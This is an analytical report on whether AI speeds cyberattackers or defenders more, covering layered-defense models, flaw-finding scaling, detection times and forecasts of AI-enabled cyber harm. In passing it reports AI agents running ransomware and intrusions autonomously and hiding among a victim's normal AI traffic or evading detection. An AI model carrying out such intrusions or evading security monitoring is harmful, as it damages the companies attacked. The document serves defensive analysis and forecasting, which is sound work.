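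Many such firms have escaped serious attack so far. Murphy and Stone attribute this to a shortage of skilled attackers, who are far outnumbered by vulnerable companies. Attackers skip a target when they expect to earn less from it than the attack costs. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a 2% chance of earning $20,000. The expected return is $400, which doesn't justify $2,000 of skilled labor. But the median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest simulated network cost $168. At that price the same firm becomes worth attacking, though finding a way in and collecting the ransom would add to the cost.

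So these firms face more attacks, and attackers exploit new flaws sooner, just when the firms would need to catch up. Murphy and Stone expect defensive AI to reach these firms slowly. They think AI could inventory a company's machines and spot suspicious network traffic, and they expect defenders to eventually gain a decisive advantage in monitoring. But monitoring software has to fit each company's own mix of systems, which takes money and staff, while software that reviews code works much the same way everywhere. If many firms start looking for security staff after a wave of attacks, there won't be enough to hire.

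Their main example is the credit-reporting company Equifax. On March 6, 2017, the maker of a widely used piece of web software announced a serious flaw in it. Equifax began patching at once but missed one old application. Attackers got in on May 13 and copied the records of about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed the unusual traffic 76 days later. An internal audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and an accurate list of the company's computer systems. An AI tool that kept such a list might well have found the forgotten application. But Equifax already had a written warning and the money for better tools, and still didn't act in time, so cheaper AI alone would not necessarily have prevented the breach.

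One answer to Murphy and Stone is that small firms can pay a managed detection and response service to run these tools for them. The service's analysts use the same software to watch many customers' networks at once. Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, or about five with holidays. If each costs $100,000 a year, a manufacturer with 200 employees would pay $500,000 a year for around-the-clock coverage by one analyst. Shared among 100 customers, that coverage would cost each of them $5,000 a year.

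The provider also spreads AI across its customers. It has to connect and tune a new triage system only once for each type of security product, and every customer who uses that product benefits. Findings from CrowdStrike's hunters led to more than a million new detections and possible preventions in its software within a year, and these reach customers too small to have found any of them. QNET got automatic isolation in the same way, as a feature of software it already used.

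Customers of managed detection and response services do find intruders sooner. SC Media's *MDR vs IR* reports that across the 413 cases in Sophos' 2025 edition, the median dwell time was one day for monitored customers and seven days for companies that called for help after an attack. The gap partly reflects differences between the two groups of companies and between the attacks they faced. Ransomware made up 65% of the emergency cases and 29% of the managed ones. The figures also don't separate what the provider's AI contributed from what its people did.

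Managed services solve the shortage of staff much better than they solve the other problems Murphy and Stone describe. A firm that thinks nobody will attack it won't buy the service, and a firm that buys it may not install the monitoring everywhere. In early 2024, according to Microsoft, attackers tried to encrypt about 2,100 user devices and 1,000 servers at a multinational company that had Defender on the user devices and another company's product on the servers. Defender protected more than 99% of the devices in the second wave of the attack, and the attackers encrypted every server that ran the other product. Microsoft presents this as a failure of its rival's product, but servers with no protection at all would have fared no better.

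Response time also depends on the contract. Some customers let the provider isolate a machine at any hour, while others want a phone call first. If a small firm requires the call and its only IT manager turns off his phone at night, an attacker who gets in at 22:00 will have until morning, even if the firm pays for round-the-clock analysts with the best AI available.

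## Do the arguments about offense and defense favor one side?

People argued over whether hacking favors the attacker long before AI could hack. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, collected nine arguments for each side from that literature and asked how AI would change them. He found that scholars seem to lean toward the attacker but have reached no consensus. Most of the arguments compare the cost of an attack with the cost of preventing it, and only some concern whether the attacker or the defender finishes first.

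### One success is enough

A defender has to stop every attack, because an attacker who fails a hundred times can still succeed on the next attempt. AI seems to add to this disadvantage by making each attempt cheaper.

The best reply is that a single attempt has to get past every defense in its way. Worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have attacked on a huge scale for decades. But every copy tries the same trick, so a company that stops one copy usually stops them all. AI agents could each try something different. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) models what would happen then. If each defense fails with probability p and an attempt has to get past n defenses, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

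1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

If an attacker must get past ten weak defenses that each fail 43% of the time, there is about a 0.1% chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. Adding 17 more such defenses keeps the chance below 0.1% even if the attacker makes five million attempts, a million times as many.

That works only if the layers fail independently, and a stolen administrator login gets past many of them at once. If one attempt in 100,000 comes with such a login, five million attempts will include about 50, and extra layers won't stop them. Each layer also costs money and gets in employees' way, as Lohn points out, and 27 layers are a lot to maintain.

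### Failed attempts are cheap

A failed attempt can also teach the attacker something. In another version of Lohn's model, an attacker who has beaten a defense once can always beat it again. Suppose a company has 15 defenses and each stops 95% of attempts by someone who hasn't yet beaten it. An attacker who learned nothing would practically never get past all 15, but one who learns gets through after about 285 failures on average.

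But each failed attempt may reveal the attacker. If the defender notices 5% of attempts, removes the attacker and repairs the damage, a given attacker has about one chance in two million of getting through undetected. The table shows the results for 100,000 such attackers, and how they change if one of the numbers is different.

| Attackers | Attempts the defender notices | Chance that at least one attacker succeeds |
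|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5% | 4% |
| 200,000 | 5% | 9% |
| 100,000 | 10% | about 1 in 100 million |
| 100,000 | 2.5% | almost 100% |

Doubling the number of attackers has little effect here, but halving the share of attempts that the defender notices badly weakens the defense. Losing little from a failed attempt therefore helps attackers mostly when the defender doesn't notice the failure.

Lohn sounded more worried after Anthropic disclosed the spies' use of Claude. CSET, the Georgetown center where he works, summarized his op-ed in *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), which warns that layered defense could break down against adaptive attackers at large scale. That is possible in his model too, where the layers hold against learning attackers only while the defender keeps noticing them.

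### Mistakes and slow adoption

An attacker can accept errors that a defender can't. If an agent crashes a victim's server by accident, the attacker loses one target. A faulty update that CrowdStrike, a security company, shipped in 2024 grounded airline flights. In the Hack The Box contest, the defending agents' repairs often broke the services they were protecting.

Defenders can make up some of this by slowing the attacker down. Lohn suggests that a company could require a person's approval before anyone encrypts a drive, deletes important files or transfers a lot of data. AI doesn't help attackers much against such limits, because the network determines how fast files copy, and a drive encrypts equally fast whether a person or an agent gives the command. Copying 500 gigabytes takes a little over an hour over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and 11 hours if the company limits transfers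 to a tenth of that speed. The limit would annoy employees who move large files, and it wouldn't stop a thief who wants only a small customer database.

Defenders are also slower to adopt new tools. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that no standard methods exist for checking the quality of AI security tools. This makes the tools hard to adopt in critical sectors, where reliability is essential, but it doesn't slow attackers. Lohn adds that defenders are also slowed by purchasing rules, hiring delays and the approvals needed before anyone may wipe an infected machine.

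One remedy he considers is to approve a product once and let in all later releases automatically. That would get new defenses to customers sooner, but it would also let in the next faulty update.

A better answer to slow adoption is that defenders can share what they learn. When a security company discovers a new technique, it can update all its customers' software at once. Attackers have to be more careful about sharing, because defenders read their forums and study their tools. Caleb Withers concluded in a report for the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) that AI has historically favored defenders because it let them quickly scale up their responses to new threats. He warned that more autonomous models could reverse this. The need for people has often held attackers back, he argued, so they have the most to gain from agents that can work without human help.

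Sharing helps only the companies that use the shared tools, and late adopters often don't.

### The defender's home ground

One argument in defenders' favor is that an intrusion takes many steps, and each is a chance to notice it. But the earlier calculation showed that noticing an intrusion helps little if the response comes too late.

Lohn points out that a state whose cyberattack takes months to set up has to start long before a war, which gives the defender months to find it. If AI cuts the preparation to days, the attacker can wait until just before the war. The attacker would gain from this even if AI sped up the defender more. But if any part of the preparation stays slow, the attacker still has to start early.

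Defenders also choose which machines on their networks can connect to each other, which software runs and what the logs record. Lohn expects that expert-level AI, if widely available, could let a small firm set up its network as carefully as a large one. Small firms might even become harder targets than large ones, because they have less to attack.

In practice, many owners don't know their own networks well. Rob Joyce, then head of the US National Security Agency's hacking team, said that his people put in the time to know a network better than those who had designed it. They knew which technologies were actually there, not just which ones the owners had meant to use. AI could help a company make an accurate inventory, but it can also help an intruder explore faster. The company has the advantage if it completes its inventory before the intruder arrives.

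Unit 42's September case weakens Lohn's related argument that defenders would have better AI during an intrusion. Lohn reasoned that defenders can run large models on their own hardware and give them all the data they need, while an intruder would have to run a small model on the victim's machines or send data to a larger one outside, and either could set off an alert. The agents in the September case used the victim's own AI services instead. The victim paid for the computing, and the attacker's requests were hard to tell apart from the company's normal AI traffic.

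Defenders can also use backups, manual controls and paper ballots to limit the damage from an attack they fail to stop. Ji and Lohn, writing in the trade publication CyberScoop, urge the US government and companies to shorten recovery times and test how systems perform under attack. A company that can rebuild its servers in a day loses much less to ransomware, even if it detects the attack too late. Fast recovery doesn't help with stolen data, which nobody can make secret again.

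### Finding the flaws first

The most hopeful argument for defenders is that they can use AI to find and fix software flaws before anyone exploits them. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. In the final, the competing AI systems searched real software in which the organizers had planted flaws. They found 77% of these flaws and patched 61%.

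Bengio and colleagues credit the 77% to a single system, but DARPA's figures are for all the finalists combined, so a company that runs one of these tools should expect less. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. Newer models find far more. According to Nguyen, who works on AI at the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that its Mythos model had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser.

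Attackers can use such tools too. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when both sides search harder for flaws. Their model covers zero days, which are flaws that the attacker knows about and the defender doesn't.

Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The defender has missed a share (N − D)/N of all the flaws, so on average the same share of the attacker's finds are zero days:

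zero days = A × (N − D) / N

The table shows a program with 100 flaws when both sides search equally hard.

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Zero days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 30 | 70% | 21 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 70 | 30% | 21 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so almost everything the attacker finds is a zero day. At that stage, more searching by both sides gives the attacker more zero days. Once both have found half the flaws, the number of flaws both have found grows faster than the attacker's list, and further searching by both sides helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a small defending army leaves gaps in a long border and a large one can fill them.

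The model rests on three assumptions:

- The flaws one side finds have no connection to the flaws the other side finds.
- Nobody adds new flaws while the search is going on.
- Each extra unit of effort finds equally many flaws until none are left.

Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that reasonable changes to these assumptions don't remove the basic pattern, but such changes can still matter a lot. For example, the defender is better off when both sides' tools find the same flaws. Suppose both sides have tools as good as DARPA's finalists combined, and the defender leaves 39 of every 100 flaws unpatched. If the tools find flaws independently, the attacker finds 77% of those 39, or 30. If both sides use the same tool and it finds the same flaws each time, the attacker finds only the 16 that the defender found but didn't patch.

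AI is writing a lot of new code, and the flaws in it help attackers. Defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers add them, or they will never find them all.

In the model, a flaw is also harmless once the defender has found it. Real companies can take weeks or months to install a patch, and some never do. Murphy and Stone object that the scaling argument assumes defenders will invest at all. If the attacker finds 90 of the 100 flaws and the defender still finds only 10, the attacker has 81 zero days.

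Defenders may not have long to use a better model before attackers get one. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, reported Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were released seven months after the April announcement, which is rough evidence for the short end of that estimate. However, AISI's comparison with Mythos 5 tested whole attacks rather than the search for flaws.

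Most of the intrusions Sophos investigated began with weaknesses such as stolen passwords, not with unpatched flaws, so even a perfect search for software flaws would not prevent most intrusions.

### Does detection speed scale the same way?

The scaling argument doesn't apply well to detection. It works for software flaws because their number is limited and a fixed flaw usually stays fixed, so a defender who spends enough can find and fix them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this saturation.

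Monitoring partly fits this pattern. Attackers exploit the machines a company doesn't watch, but a company has a limited number of machines, so with more spending on monitoring it could watch nearly all of them.

Speed has no such end point. A defender who cuts detection from ten hours to one gains nothing against an attacker who also becomes ten times faster. The defender also has to outpace the attacker again in every new intrusion. Watching a machine doesn't protect it if the response takes longer than the attack, but the model assumes that an attack on a fully covered point fails. The model also has only one round and doesn't represent time. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that adding rounds wouldn't change the pattern, but they had not explored this in depth.

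Lohn does include time. In his model, each defense delays the attacker, and the defender may find the attacker during the delay. If the attacker needs τ hours per defense, the defender finds intruders at a rate of λ per hour, and there are n defenses, the chance of getting through unseen is

e^(−λτn)

If both sides become ten times faster, λ grows tenfold and τ shrinks tenfold, so each attack's chance of success stays the same. But the attacker can make more attacks in a year. With seven defenses, each with λτ = 1, an attack has a 0.09% chance of success. If the attacker makes 100 attacks a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9%. If both sides get ten times faster and the attacker makes 1,000 attacks, that chance rises to 60%, and the company needs three more defenses to bring it back below 9%.

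A difference in speed matters more. If only the attacker becomes faster, even just twice as fast, each attack has a 3% chance of succeeding. Even with 100 attacks a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95%, and the company would need twice as many defenses to make up for it. It is probably too pessimistic to assume that attackers would spend all the time they save on the same company, since most criminals would move on to easier victims.

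### Faster or better hidden?

An attacker can beat a defender by finishing sooner or by being harder to notice, and it isn't obvious that AI helps with both.

Some evidence suggests that agents are conspicuous. Unit 42 recognized the agents in its September case partly by their notes and scripts. It also advises defenders to watch for bursts of requests, many simultaneous logins, and sudden use of AI models by accounts that don't normally use them. The notes and scripts may be particular to today's tools, but the bursts result from the agents' speed, so an attacker can't easily avoid them without slowing down.

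The most quoted number, from CrowdStrike, is that AI agents set off 2.5 times as many detection leads as people did in the first quarter of 2026, according to Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026). CrowdStrike's press release instead describes leads from agents as growing 2.5 times as fast as leads from people, which would leave open which group sets off more. The first reading is more likely right, because CrowdStrike's own blog supports it and Adam Meyers told CyberScoop that agent-driven behavior had "surged past human triggers". On that reading, agents set off 71% of the two groups' combined leads.

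The ratio doesn't show that a hacking agent is 2.5 times as easy to catch as a human hacker. SecurityBrief US, a technology news site, links it to the spread of coding assistants and other AI tools at work, so most of these agents probably belong to the customers. The ratio also doesn't account for how many agents and people were active. If agents did ten times as much as people on the monitored machines, they would set off fewer leads per action than people would.

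If anything, the ratio suggests that intruders' agents will become harder to spot. Suppose a company used to see ten leads a day that looked like the work of an agent, one of them from an intruder. An analyst could check all ten. If employees' agents now set off 1,000 such leads a day, the intruder's lead looks the same as before but is one in about a thousand. CrowdStrike itself warns that the growth makes malicious activity harder to distinguish from expected AI behavior.

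The direct evidence that AI helps intruders hide is weaker. CrowdStrike's February 2026 announcement, as reported in Digital IT News' *CrowdStrike 2026 Global Threat Report Released* (2026), describes both attackers using AI to evade detection and intrusions that blend into normal activity. But it attributes the blending in to trusted accounts and cloud services, which attackers can use without AI. Bengio and colleagues describe experimental malware that gets new code from an AI service while it runs, to evade antivirus software. The malware stops working properly if the provider closes the attacker's account. In Irregular's tests, evasion barely improved from one model to the next. However, all of this evidence leaves out the best-hidden intruders, because nobody has detected them.

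Moving faster can also make an attacker easier to detect. Lohn notes that attackers often go slowly on purpose to avoid alerts, so AI can't shorten a quiet attack as much as a loud one. Under his formula, if a defender finds intruders at an average rate of one per ten hours, an attacker who needs ten hours stays unseen 37% of the time. An AI agent that needs only one hour stays unseen 90% of the time if it is no more conspicuous per hour, but 37% of the time if it is ten times as conspicuous. So a faster agent is more likely to stay unseen only if its speed increases by a larger factor than its conspicuousness per hour. Nobody has published a comparison of those two increases for people and agents attacking the same network.

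The formula assumes that the defender removes an intruder the moment it notices one. If the response has to wait for a manager's approval, speed matters more than stealth, because a fast agent can finish the attack even after setting off an alert. If software isolates machines within minutes, the same agent has to avoid setting off the alert. Faster containment would therefore give criminals more reason to avoid detection.

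Spies already have that reason, and AI may help them by watching a network for months with little human effort. AI could then make long, quiet intrusions more common even as it makes ransomware faster.

### Which arguments are about speed?

| Argument | Side it favors | Mainly about | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success is enough | attacker | scale | whether the defenses fail independently |
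| Failed attempts are cheap | attacker | cost | how many failures the defender notices |
| Attackers can accept errors | attacker | speed and cost | whether the defender can undo a wrong response |
| Defenders adopt tools slowly | attacker | cost, and a delay of months rather than hours | who installs updates for late adopters |
| An intrusion has many steps | defender | speed | response time |
| Defenders can redesign their systems | defender | cost, and speed where they slow the attacker down | whether they know what they own |
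| Defenders can fix flaws first | defender | scale | how fast companies install patches |

Lohn concludes there is no single answer, because AI will strengthen some arguments on each side and weaken others. Bengio and colleagues also leave the question open, partly because the answer depends on decisions about who gets access to the models, what research receives funding and which standards apply. In their February 2026 report, they wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack, but this is out of date because Sysdig has since described the first ransomware attack run by an AI agent.

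The arguments about cost and scale mostly concern how many attacks a company will face and how many will get in. Defenders could fix flaws so quickly that intrusions become rare and still be too slow to stop most intruders who use a stolen password. The many steps an intruder must take once inside favor the defender, but the fear of a wrong response favors the attacker. Both effects depend on how quickly the company is willing to act on an alert, which remains the company's decision even if AI makes a quick response easier.

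## What do forecasters expect, and how could a forecast be checked?

Many arguments about offense and defense depend on quantities that nobody has measured, such as how many failed attempts a defender notices. A forecaster still has to give a number, which can be checked against later events. Nobody seems to have published a forecast of whether AI will speed up attackers more than the defenders who must detect them. Published forecasts mostly cover what AI will let attackers do or how much damage attackers will cause.

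### Britain's forecast to 2027

The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024, a forecast for the next two years. In May 2025 it published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which draws on classified intelligence as well as public sources. The agency words each judgment with a standard phrase, and the government assigns each phrase a range of probabilities.

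| Judgment for the period to 2027 | Wording | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI will further shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation | almost certainly | 95% or more |
| Skilled attackers will use AI automation to evade detection and work at larger scale | highly likely | 80–90% |
| Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defenses lag or stay the same | realistic possibility | 40–50% |
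| Somebody will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | unlikely | 25–35% |
| All defenders will have access to AI | remote chance | 5% or less |

The first judgment has held up, since both Mandiant and Rapid7 found attackers exploiting flaws sooner in 2025. But Mandiant's average time to exploitation had been falling since 2018, so a forecaster could have made the same prediction without considering language models.

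Of the NCSC's judgments, the one on automated attacks looks worst today. Fourteen months later, Sysdig described a ransomware attack run by an AI agent, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing their steps. Whether either attack counts depends on the meaning of "end-to-end" and "advanced". A person supplied the ransomware agent's logins, and Hugging Face's engineers thought a capable human could have found the flaws the agents used. Even if one does count, an event with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten, so one such event doesn't show that the NCSC judged badly.

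The NCSC's forecasts about defenders came closest to addressing the race between attackers and defenders. It expected that there would almost certainly be a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that don't. It also thought it highly likely that skilled attackers working with AI would be harder to identify, track and stop unless defenders got effective AI help. That forecast is conditional and leaves open how many defenders will get the help in time.

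The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) extends the projections to 2028. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the AI chapter in the agency's latest annual review, calls it highly likely that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, but its headline makes no similar judgment about defenders' speed. According to The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026), the agency also considers it highly likely that by 2028 attackers will use AI tools against known weaknesses in aging infrastructure technology.

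In November 2026 the agency's head, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that vendors are finding far more flaws but that experts have not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Horne gave no number, but his warning could easily be checked against the agency's own count. Earlier in 2026 the agency said it was handling four nationally significant incidents a week. If that figure is still near four in the summer of 2027, the warning was wrong or early.

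### What panels and crowds expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests). Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers from May and June 2026, including forecasts of the yearly cybercrime losses that people will report to the FBI. The table gives the median expert's forecasts of these losses for two scenarios, one in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans by then.

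| AI progress | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

Reported losses grew about 27% a year, from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the experts' forecast for 2031 implies growth of only about 22% a year from 2025. Either they expect defenses and habits to adapt, or their forecast is too low.

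These losses are weak evidence about detection, because many respondents expected AI-enabled deception, such as deepfakes and personalized messages, to drive the increase. Someone can lose money by wiring it to a fake relative without any intruder entering a network. Some respondents who forecast high losses argued that AI favors attackers, citing old systems and human behavior, but the survey had no question about the probability of that.

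Other surveys cover catastrophes. The median expert in the same panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the public 35%. Cyberattacks were among the causes respondents named most often. The institute has also begun to collect forecasts from AI models, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard that takes the median forecast of four leading models. The dashboard includes forecasts of the harm cyber incidents cause, but not of how long they last.

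Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, asked groups of 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write "elite exploits" within three months. These are attack programs that spread through widely used software without users clicking anything. The median expert answered 2031 and the median superforecaster 2029. The survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026, before Anthropic's Mythos model showed how good AI had become at writing exploits. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative.

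Questions on public forecasting sites have mostly been about disasters. On Metaculus, where anyone can enter a forecast, *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) had two versions with different deadlines. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) was about damage from an AI cyberattack. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked a similar question about attacks linked to a state.

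| Question | Forecasters | Last forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major attack that makes important use of a language model, before September 30, 2024 | 32 | 35% | no |
| The same, before January 1, 2025 | 132 | 0.4% | no |
| Infrastructure disaster over $1 billion from an AI cyberattack, before 2025 | 84 | 0.5% | no |
| State-linked AI attack that disrupts critical infrastructure in a G20 country | 67 | 4% | no |

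One common way to grade such answers is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. A lower score is better. The 35% forecast scores 0.12 and the 0.4% forecast scores almost zero. But the larger group could revise its answer until December 31, 2024, when anyone could see that the attack hadn't come, and a forecast made that late is far less useful than one made a year ahead.

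### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasters have predicted AI capabilities less accurately than disasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from 421 people, most of them fairly junior AI professionals who expected fast progress. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from professional competitions, the best model had solved 35% when they answered. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, but the best model reached 82%. Their forecasts were close on most of the other benchmarks.

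The Swift Centre's *UK Ransomware forecasts* (2025) shows how relying on an out-of-date leaderboard can distort a forecast. In spring 2025 its forecasters gave a 39% chance that a model would pass 30% on Cybench by the end of August. The public leaderboard they relied on showed a best score of 22.5%, although Epoch AI's figure for the start of the year was already above 30%. One forecaster thought it 95% likely that a capable enough model would exist by the deadline, but gave the question only 45% because the leaderboard was rarely up to date. The group's 39% was therefore partly a forecast of whether the leaderboard would be updated.

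The same group expected victims to report 341 ransomware attacks to the NCSC in the year to August 2025, up from 317 the year before, with an 80% range of 276 to 431. Their estimate rose only to 353 if a model passed 30%. Even people who thought AI would help attackers more than defenders doubted that the effect would show up in the yearly count so soon.

In October, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts less so. For example, most forecasters expected models to reach three-hour software tasks, at an 80% success rate, by the end of 2026, but models got there in April.

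*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, erred the other way by describing a very rapid takeoff. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%. Todd puts it at 70% to 90%.

Todd's result doesn't directly apply to forecasts of harm. A model's new skill shows up on a benchmark within days, but it does damage only once somebody has built a tool around it, chosen victims and broken into their systems. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. State of AI's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* covers a prediction that an attack using deepfakes or agents would trigger the first emergency NATO or UN debate on AI security. That had not happened by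 July 2026, although agents had by then done most of the work in a Chinese spying campaign.

Forecasts of attack speed probably fall between the two. Todd's finding is a reason to expect capable attack agents sooner than most surveys suggest, but they will affect the yearly averages from incident-response firms only once they carry out a good share of all intrusions.

### What sellers predict

Swift Centre's forecasters discussed an interview from late 2024 in which Amazon's security chief said that attacks across the internet had grown from about 100 million a day to 750 million within the year. He said generative AI was "without a doubt" the cause. CrowdStrike saw intrusion activity rise by only 27% in the year to June 2025. The two figures count different things, and most of Amazon's 750 million were presumably automated attempts that failed. Only Amazon's figure supports the claim that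 AI changed everything in a year, and companies that sell defenses gain when their customers fear fast attackers.

Public agencies have the same interest to a lesser degree. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) announcement warned about AI attacks and called for urgent investment, and an agency that wants companies to spend more has little reason to understate the threat.

Forecasters who stand to gain from a prediction can still be right. In Todd's comparison, the heads of AI companies had the most to gain from optimism but were only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18. However, they were predicting products they were building themselves, while security vendors predict what criminals will do and often supply the data used to check those predictions. The most useful vendor predictions give a number and a date and can be tested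 against someone else's data.

### Three numbers for 2027

If Mandiant and CrowdStrike keep to their usual schedule, both will publish figures for 2026 in the first half of 2027. Readers can then score two of the following questions, but nobody yet publishes the figure needed to score the last one.

| Question | Latest value | What a fall would suggest | What else could cause a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
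| Median dwell time in *M-Trends 2027* | 14 days | attackers finish sooner or defenders notice sooner | more ransomware or fewer spies in the sample |
| Average breakout time in CrowdStrike's next Global Threat Report | 29 minutes | criminals reach a second machine faster | a new count that includes automated attacks |
| Share of intrusions stopped before impact | none published | attackers are winning more often | more victims who call for help only after the damage |

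The overall dwell time is the least useful of these unless Mandiant splits it by type of attack. The median for ransomware cases that end with a ransom note mostly reflects how fast attackers work, while the median for espionage reflects how fast victims and outsiders notice. Attackers would probably be gaining if the ransomware median fell while the 122-day espionage median stayed the same, and defenders would probably be gaining if only the espionage median fell.

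For intrusions that victims discover themselves, the median time to detection was 9 days in 2025. It has hardly changed since 2023, so a fall to 6 days would be notable. But the median could also rise in a year when defenders improved, if they used AI to search old logs and found intrusions they had long missed.

Breakout time has fallen by an average of 30% a year since 2022, and would be about 20 minutes in 2026 if that rate continued. Three yearly changes are too few to give a sensible range around that figure. A scorable question would ask about criminal intrusions in which a person types the commands, counted as CrowdStrike counted them for 2025, and would be void if the company changed its method. A rise would be harder to interpret than a fall, because attackers might be slower or the fastest might have moved to cloud applications, where there is no breakout to measure.

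The share of intrusions stopped before impact is the measure closest to the real question, but also the easiest to distort. Suppose a security provider sees 100 intrusions in a year and stops 50. The next year, cheap AI agents bring 1,000 intrusions, mostly clumsy ones, and the provider stops 900. The share stopped rises from 50% to 90%, but the number of customers who suffer damage doubles from 50 to 100. A forecast question should therefore cover both the share stopped and the number of customers harmed, and should define an intrusion in advance.

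Until somebody publishes that share, the best stand-in is Mandiant's figure for ransomware victims who first learned of the intrusion from the attacker, which was 44% in 2025. A rise would suggest that more defenders noticed too late. But the figure would fall if criminals stole data quietly and waited weeks before demanding money, because outsiders would have more time to warn the victims first.

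### A forecast for M-Trends 2027

A simple forecast of the next median dwell time needs only the series since 2011. The median fell from 416 days to 14 in 14 yearly changes, an average fall of about 22% a year:

(14 / 416)^(1/14) = 0.785

14 days × 0.785 = 11 days

The table tests the same method on earlier years, using only the changes known at the time, against a forecast that nothing would change.

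| Year | Average past change | No change | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 15.6 days | 21 days | 16 days |
| 2023 | 11.9 days | 16 days | 10 days |
| 2024 | 7.3 days | 10 days | 11 days |
| 2025 | 8.3 days | 11 days | 14 days |

The method did better in the first two years and worse in the last two, when the long decline had stopped. A forecast for 2026 should therefore lie between 11 and 14 days, and 12 is a fair guess. Applying each of the 14 past changes to today's 14 days gives results from 6 to 18 days, all but one of them at least 8. An 80% range of 8 to 18 days seems about right, since the past changes come from a time when criminals had no AI agents.

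Suppose the figure comes out at exactly 12. The earlier calculations with exponentially distributed dwell times can show how little this would reveal. Take ransomware as 13% of Mandiant's cases, as in 2025, and assume it still has the five-day median of 2023. The other cases then need a median of about 16.4 days to give 14 overall. From that starting point:

- If ransomware returns to its 2023 share of 23% and nobody gets any faster, the median falls to 12.3 days.
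- If ransomware groups become five times as fast, the median falls only to 13.1 days.
- If defenders find five old, months-long intrusions for every 100 cases they already find, the median rises to 15.1 days.

If attackers became five times faster, it would be a disaster for many companies, but median dwell time would move by less than a day, well within the forecast's range. Even if ransomware attacks were instant, the median would be 13.1 days, because nearly all ransomware cases are already shorter than the median. Forecasting dwell time accurately would mostly mean predicting which clients call Mandiant.

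### Timing both sides of the same intrusion

To settle the question, somebody has to time the attacker and the defender in the same intrusions and include the intrusions that the defender stopped. Each record would need:

- the time of initial access, and how investigators established it
- the time the defender recognized the intrusion, and who or what raised the alarm
- the time the attacker could do no further harm
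- the time of the first theft or encryption, if there was one
- the type of attacker, and any sign that either side used AI

The stopped intrusions matter because they are where the slow attackers are. Suppose 100 intrusions last 1,000 hours in total, and the defender stops 60 of them while 40 end in theft or encryption. Averaging only the 40 successful attacks would give about 10 hours, if the times are exponentially distributed. But those 40 are the quick ones. Counting the hours that the other 60 attackers spent inside without finishing gives a better estimate:

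average time to impact = total hours inside / number of successful attacks = 1,000 / 40 = 25 hours

average time to stop an attacker = total hours inside / number of stopped attacks = 1,000 / 60 = 16.7 hours

Suppose 100 intrusions in the following year last 400 hours in total, and defenders stop only 40 of them. Dividing the total hours by the 60 intrusions that succeed gives an average of 6.7 hours for attackers, down from 25. Dividing by the 40 that defenders stop gives 10 hours for defenders, down from 16.7. Attackers have become 3.75 times as fast and defenders 1.67 times as fast. Average dwell time would fall from 10 hours to 4, but that figure alone would not show which side had sped up more.

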